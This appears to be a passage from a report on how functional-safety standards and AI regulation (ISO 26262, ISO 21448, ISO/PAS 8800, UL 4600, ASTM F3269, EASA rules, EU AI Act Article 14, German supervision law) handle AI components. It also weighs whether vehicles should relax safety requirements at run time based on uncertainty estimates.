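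The new edition will also specify which kinds of AI the standard covers. It relies on a classification from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). In that classification, existing safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for class III. According to the draft scope that the British standards body BSI published for comment, IEC 61508 will apply to class I software, and to class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. That specification was unfinished in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a draft of one of its parts.

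A developer can still use a neural network if a simpler system keeps it safe. The ISO/IEC report covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* says the main measures include backup systems without AI and limits on an AI component's outputs. A supervisor that compares a radar distance with a fixed limit could therefore meet IEC 61508 in full, but if the supervisor relies on a neural network's uncertainty estimate, the developer again faces the problem of classifying the network.

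### The rule against splitting situations

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Under the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), engineers assess hazards and set safety goals in the concept phase, long before anyone drives the car. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the hardware part of the third edition on 14 October 2026, so the 2018 edition will apply for some time.

The integrity level of a safety goal depends partly on exposure, the share of driving time that a car spends in the hazardous situation. Engineers could therefore lower the level by defining situations very narrowly. Suppose that another vehicle is close behind for 20% of driving time, and that braking without cause could then kill someone, with little that drivers could do about it. Exposure above 10% is in the highest class, so the goal gets level D, the strictest. If engineers divide the same situation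 into 25 combinations of speed, weather and road type, each takes up 0.8% of driving time. Exposure is then below 1%, which lowers the level to B for every combination, although the car is no safer.

A clause in the part on the concept phase forbids this. It says the level of detail must not lead to "an inappropriate lowering of the ASIL" (the standard's term for the integrity level), as quoted by Groß and colleagues. Because the clause forbids only "inappropriate" lowering, requirements can still vary with the situation, such as a looser limit at low speeds, where a collision does less harm. Lower speed changes the severity, whereas the 25 combinations only divide up the exposure.

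Engineers are tempted to divide situations because exposure is hard to rate. *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination* (2014) warns that the standard's tables of situations may make the exposure rating too high. A reviewer therefore has to judge whether an engineer who describes a situation more precisely is correcting an overestimate.

Johansson and Sanfridson argue that this kind of risk assessment does not suit automated driving without changes. There may be a vast number of relevant situations, and the car's own decisions affect how often it meets them. For example, a car that keeps a longer distance in rain spends less time close behind others on wet roads. They instead propose a quantitative risk norm, which groups accidents by their consequences and limits how often each group may occur. If such a limit covers all driving, engineers gain nothing by dividing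 situations, because the parts have to add up to the same total. The car could also accept more risk on one road if it took correspondingly less on another, which is what dynamic dependability management needs. But the developer would have to show that the car estimates both risks correctly.

### When the car works as designed

If a car relaxes a limit exactly as its software specifies and the new limit is too loose, the car can be hazardous even though nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the system deviate from it, so this hazard falls under its companion standard, ISO 21448.

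ISO (2022) requires an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target that shows the criterion is met, such as a number of test hours without hazardous behaviour. Both must be in place before release. While driving, the car may respond to its limits, for example by restricting the function or handing control to a person. The standard also defines a fallback that can begin when the system detects that its own performance is insufficient, for example because ice is blocking a sensor. It also covers remote operators whose help could create a hazard.

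A requirement that changes at run time is harder to validate. If the criterion is one hazardous event in 10,000 hours, engineers need about 30,000 hours without such an event to support it with 95% confidence. They need that many hours under the relaxed limit alone, because a good record under the strict limit could hide a problem under the relaxed one. If the relaxed limit applies during only a tenth of driving, collecting those hours takes about 300,000 hours of ordinary driving.

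ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI components and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft explains that AI applications are too varied and change too fast for detailed requirements, so the document concentrates on how to build an assurance argument for each project. In March 2026, ISO abandoned a proposal for a second part with general requirements.

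The draft addresses uncertainty more directly than the older standards do. Its contents include deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and an annex of possible measures covers calibration, uncertainty quantification and monitoring of the surroundings. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to use these measures. The document also applies to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a supervisor that contains a trained model needs its own safety requirements and evidence.

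Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, uses a stop sign detector as an example. The detector has to locate a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres of the car. Hawkins turns this and two other requirements into a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection quality, and tests how much haze the detector tolerates before it falls below that score. While the car drives, other software can reject images that are too dark or noisy and trigger a safe state, but this monitoring doesn't change the 95%, the 80 metres or the 0.90. Engineers can revise those figures during development as they learn more about the detector.

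UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, leaves the developer more freedom. Its third edition, from 2023, sets no numerical limit on risk and prescribes no design. The developer has to argue that the product is acceptably safe, have an independent assessor review the argument, and use safety performance indicators to check it in operation. In principle, the standard allows a requirement to change at run time if the argument for it is convincing. This makes UL 4600 the most open of the standards to dynamic dependability management, but it gives the developer little protection if the argument is weak and the assessor doesn't notice.

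### Aircraft: limits around the AI

ASTM F3269, last revised in 2021, describes run-time assurance for aircraft. A complex function, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether it is about to cross a predefined limit. If it is, a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function. Developers must assure the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level the hazard requires, but need not do so for the complex function.

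The method needs no uncertainty estimate from the network because the monitor checks the aircraft's position, speed or attitude. Like Bloomfield and Rushby's guards, it works well for keeping a drone inside its airspace but less well for finding a runway by camera.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses the AI component itself in a concept paper of March 2024, which covers models that stop learning before approval. EASA expects applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions the model was designed for, and to give users an indication of how reliable an output is, which may come from an uncertainty estimate. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal rules on trustworthy AI and opened them for comment until February 2026. These rules are general, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. For now, an uncertainty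 estimate in the cockpit can inform a person or a monitor, but no EASA rule allows it to be used to loosen a certified limit.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and resist the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system in a safe state. The article does not mention uncertainty, but well-calibrated uncertainty estimates would help with most of these tasks.

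An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as safety components in road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or aircraft, which remain under the EU's existing vehicle and aviation rules. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it adds to those rules, so Article 14 will affect operators of driverless taxis only through later legislation.

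If an AI system continues to learn after sale, the Act normally requires the provider to have it reassessed after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and that the original assessment covered do not count as substantial modifications. EU law therefore distinguishes reviewed changes from unforeseen ones, much as the technical standards do.

### Technical supervision in Germany

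Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, on condition that a person is responsible for "technical supervision". This person is an operator who can switch off the driving function and approve manoeuvres from a distance, but does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. The Road Traffic Act sets out what the vehicle must do. In most of the cases below it has to enter a minimal risk condition, which normally means stopping in the safest place it can reach:

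| Situation | What the vehicle must do | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| It could continue only by breaking a traffic rule | Enter the minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send the data needed to judge them | Assess the proposal and approve it only if it is safe |
| An approved manoeuvre would endanger someone | Refuse it and enter the minimal risk condition | Contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic |
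| Its functions are impaired | Report this at once | Assess the report and take any steps needed to protect traffic |
| It reaches a system limit or the edge of its approved area, or a fault affects its driving | Stop in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on | Contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic |
| The radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it | Enter the minimal risk condition | Contact any passengers and take steps to protect traffic |

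The vehicle must also signal early enough when it needs a manoeuvre approved or its driving function switched off. Legal compliance therefore depends on how well the vehicle assesses itself, because it can stop at a system limit only if it detects the limit. An uncertainty estimate is one way to detect it, but the Act does not set an acceptable level of uncertainty or prescribe a method.

The operator cannot lower the vehicle's safety requirements either, because the vehicle has to reject a dangerous instruction. As with Waymo's cars, this check is weakest when the vehicle requests help because it has misinterpreted the scene. The Act sets no maximum number of vehicles per operator, so it does not by itself prevent a backlog of requests like the one in San Francisco.

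### Should a system relax its own requirements?

Supporters of changing requirements object that a fixed requirement has to cover the worst case even when conditions are better. Hawkins's stop-sign detector, for example, has to work at up to 80 metres to allow for the car's highest speed and its worst braking on a bad road. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road, with a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 3 m/s², can stop in about 39 metres. Suppose the detector works well up to 50 metres in light fog, but not up to 80. Under the fixed requirement, the car may not drive in that fog at all. If the required distance varied with speed and grip, it could drive safely at 50 km/h on a dry road.

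Supporters can add that the rule linking speed and grip to the required distance is itself a fixed requirement with more conditions. Engineers write it and reviewers approve it before release, so the car does not set its own standard of safety. Every car already works this way to some extent, since a safe following distance grows with speed. Worst-case assumptions can also be unsafe, for example when they make a car brake hard for water spray.

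Critics can use the same example to argue against relaxing requirements at run time. Suppose the road is icy, with a friction coefficient of 0.14, but the grip estimate indicates a dry road. The car now needs about 77 metres to stop, so it would just manage with the original 80 metres. If it has relaxed the requirement to 50 metres and first detects the sign at that distance, it enters the junction at about 31 km/h. The fixed margin was meant to cover such errors, but the car gave it up because of the wrong estimate. Distribution shift can mislead a detector and its uncertainty estimate together, so the requirement may loosen when the car most needs it to be strict.

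Burton and McDermid believe that systems that can change their own goals should not perform safety-related tasks in open environments, because nobody could be sure that the changing goals remained appropriate. They accept that this boundary will move as assurance methods improve, and that some railways and factories already run fully autonomous systems under more controlled conditions. They also want systems to cope with unforeseen events, which a system with a fixed list of responses cannot do. Their objection therefore applies much less to a car that finds a new way to stay safe than to one that changes what counts as safe.

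Supporters and critics disagree less than they appear to. Both can accept a requirement that varies with speed, which a car measures reliably and independently of its camera. Both can also accept an uncertain estimate that only makes the car more cautious, as long as the caution is not dangerous. They disagree about whether a requirement can be relaxed based on estimates of grip, fog and other conditions that the car has to infer. A supporter would allow this once the chance of error is low enough for the harm an error could cause. A critic would reply that for a serious accident this means something like one error in a million, including on roads nobody has tested, and that no developer has yet produced that evidence for an AI component.
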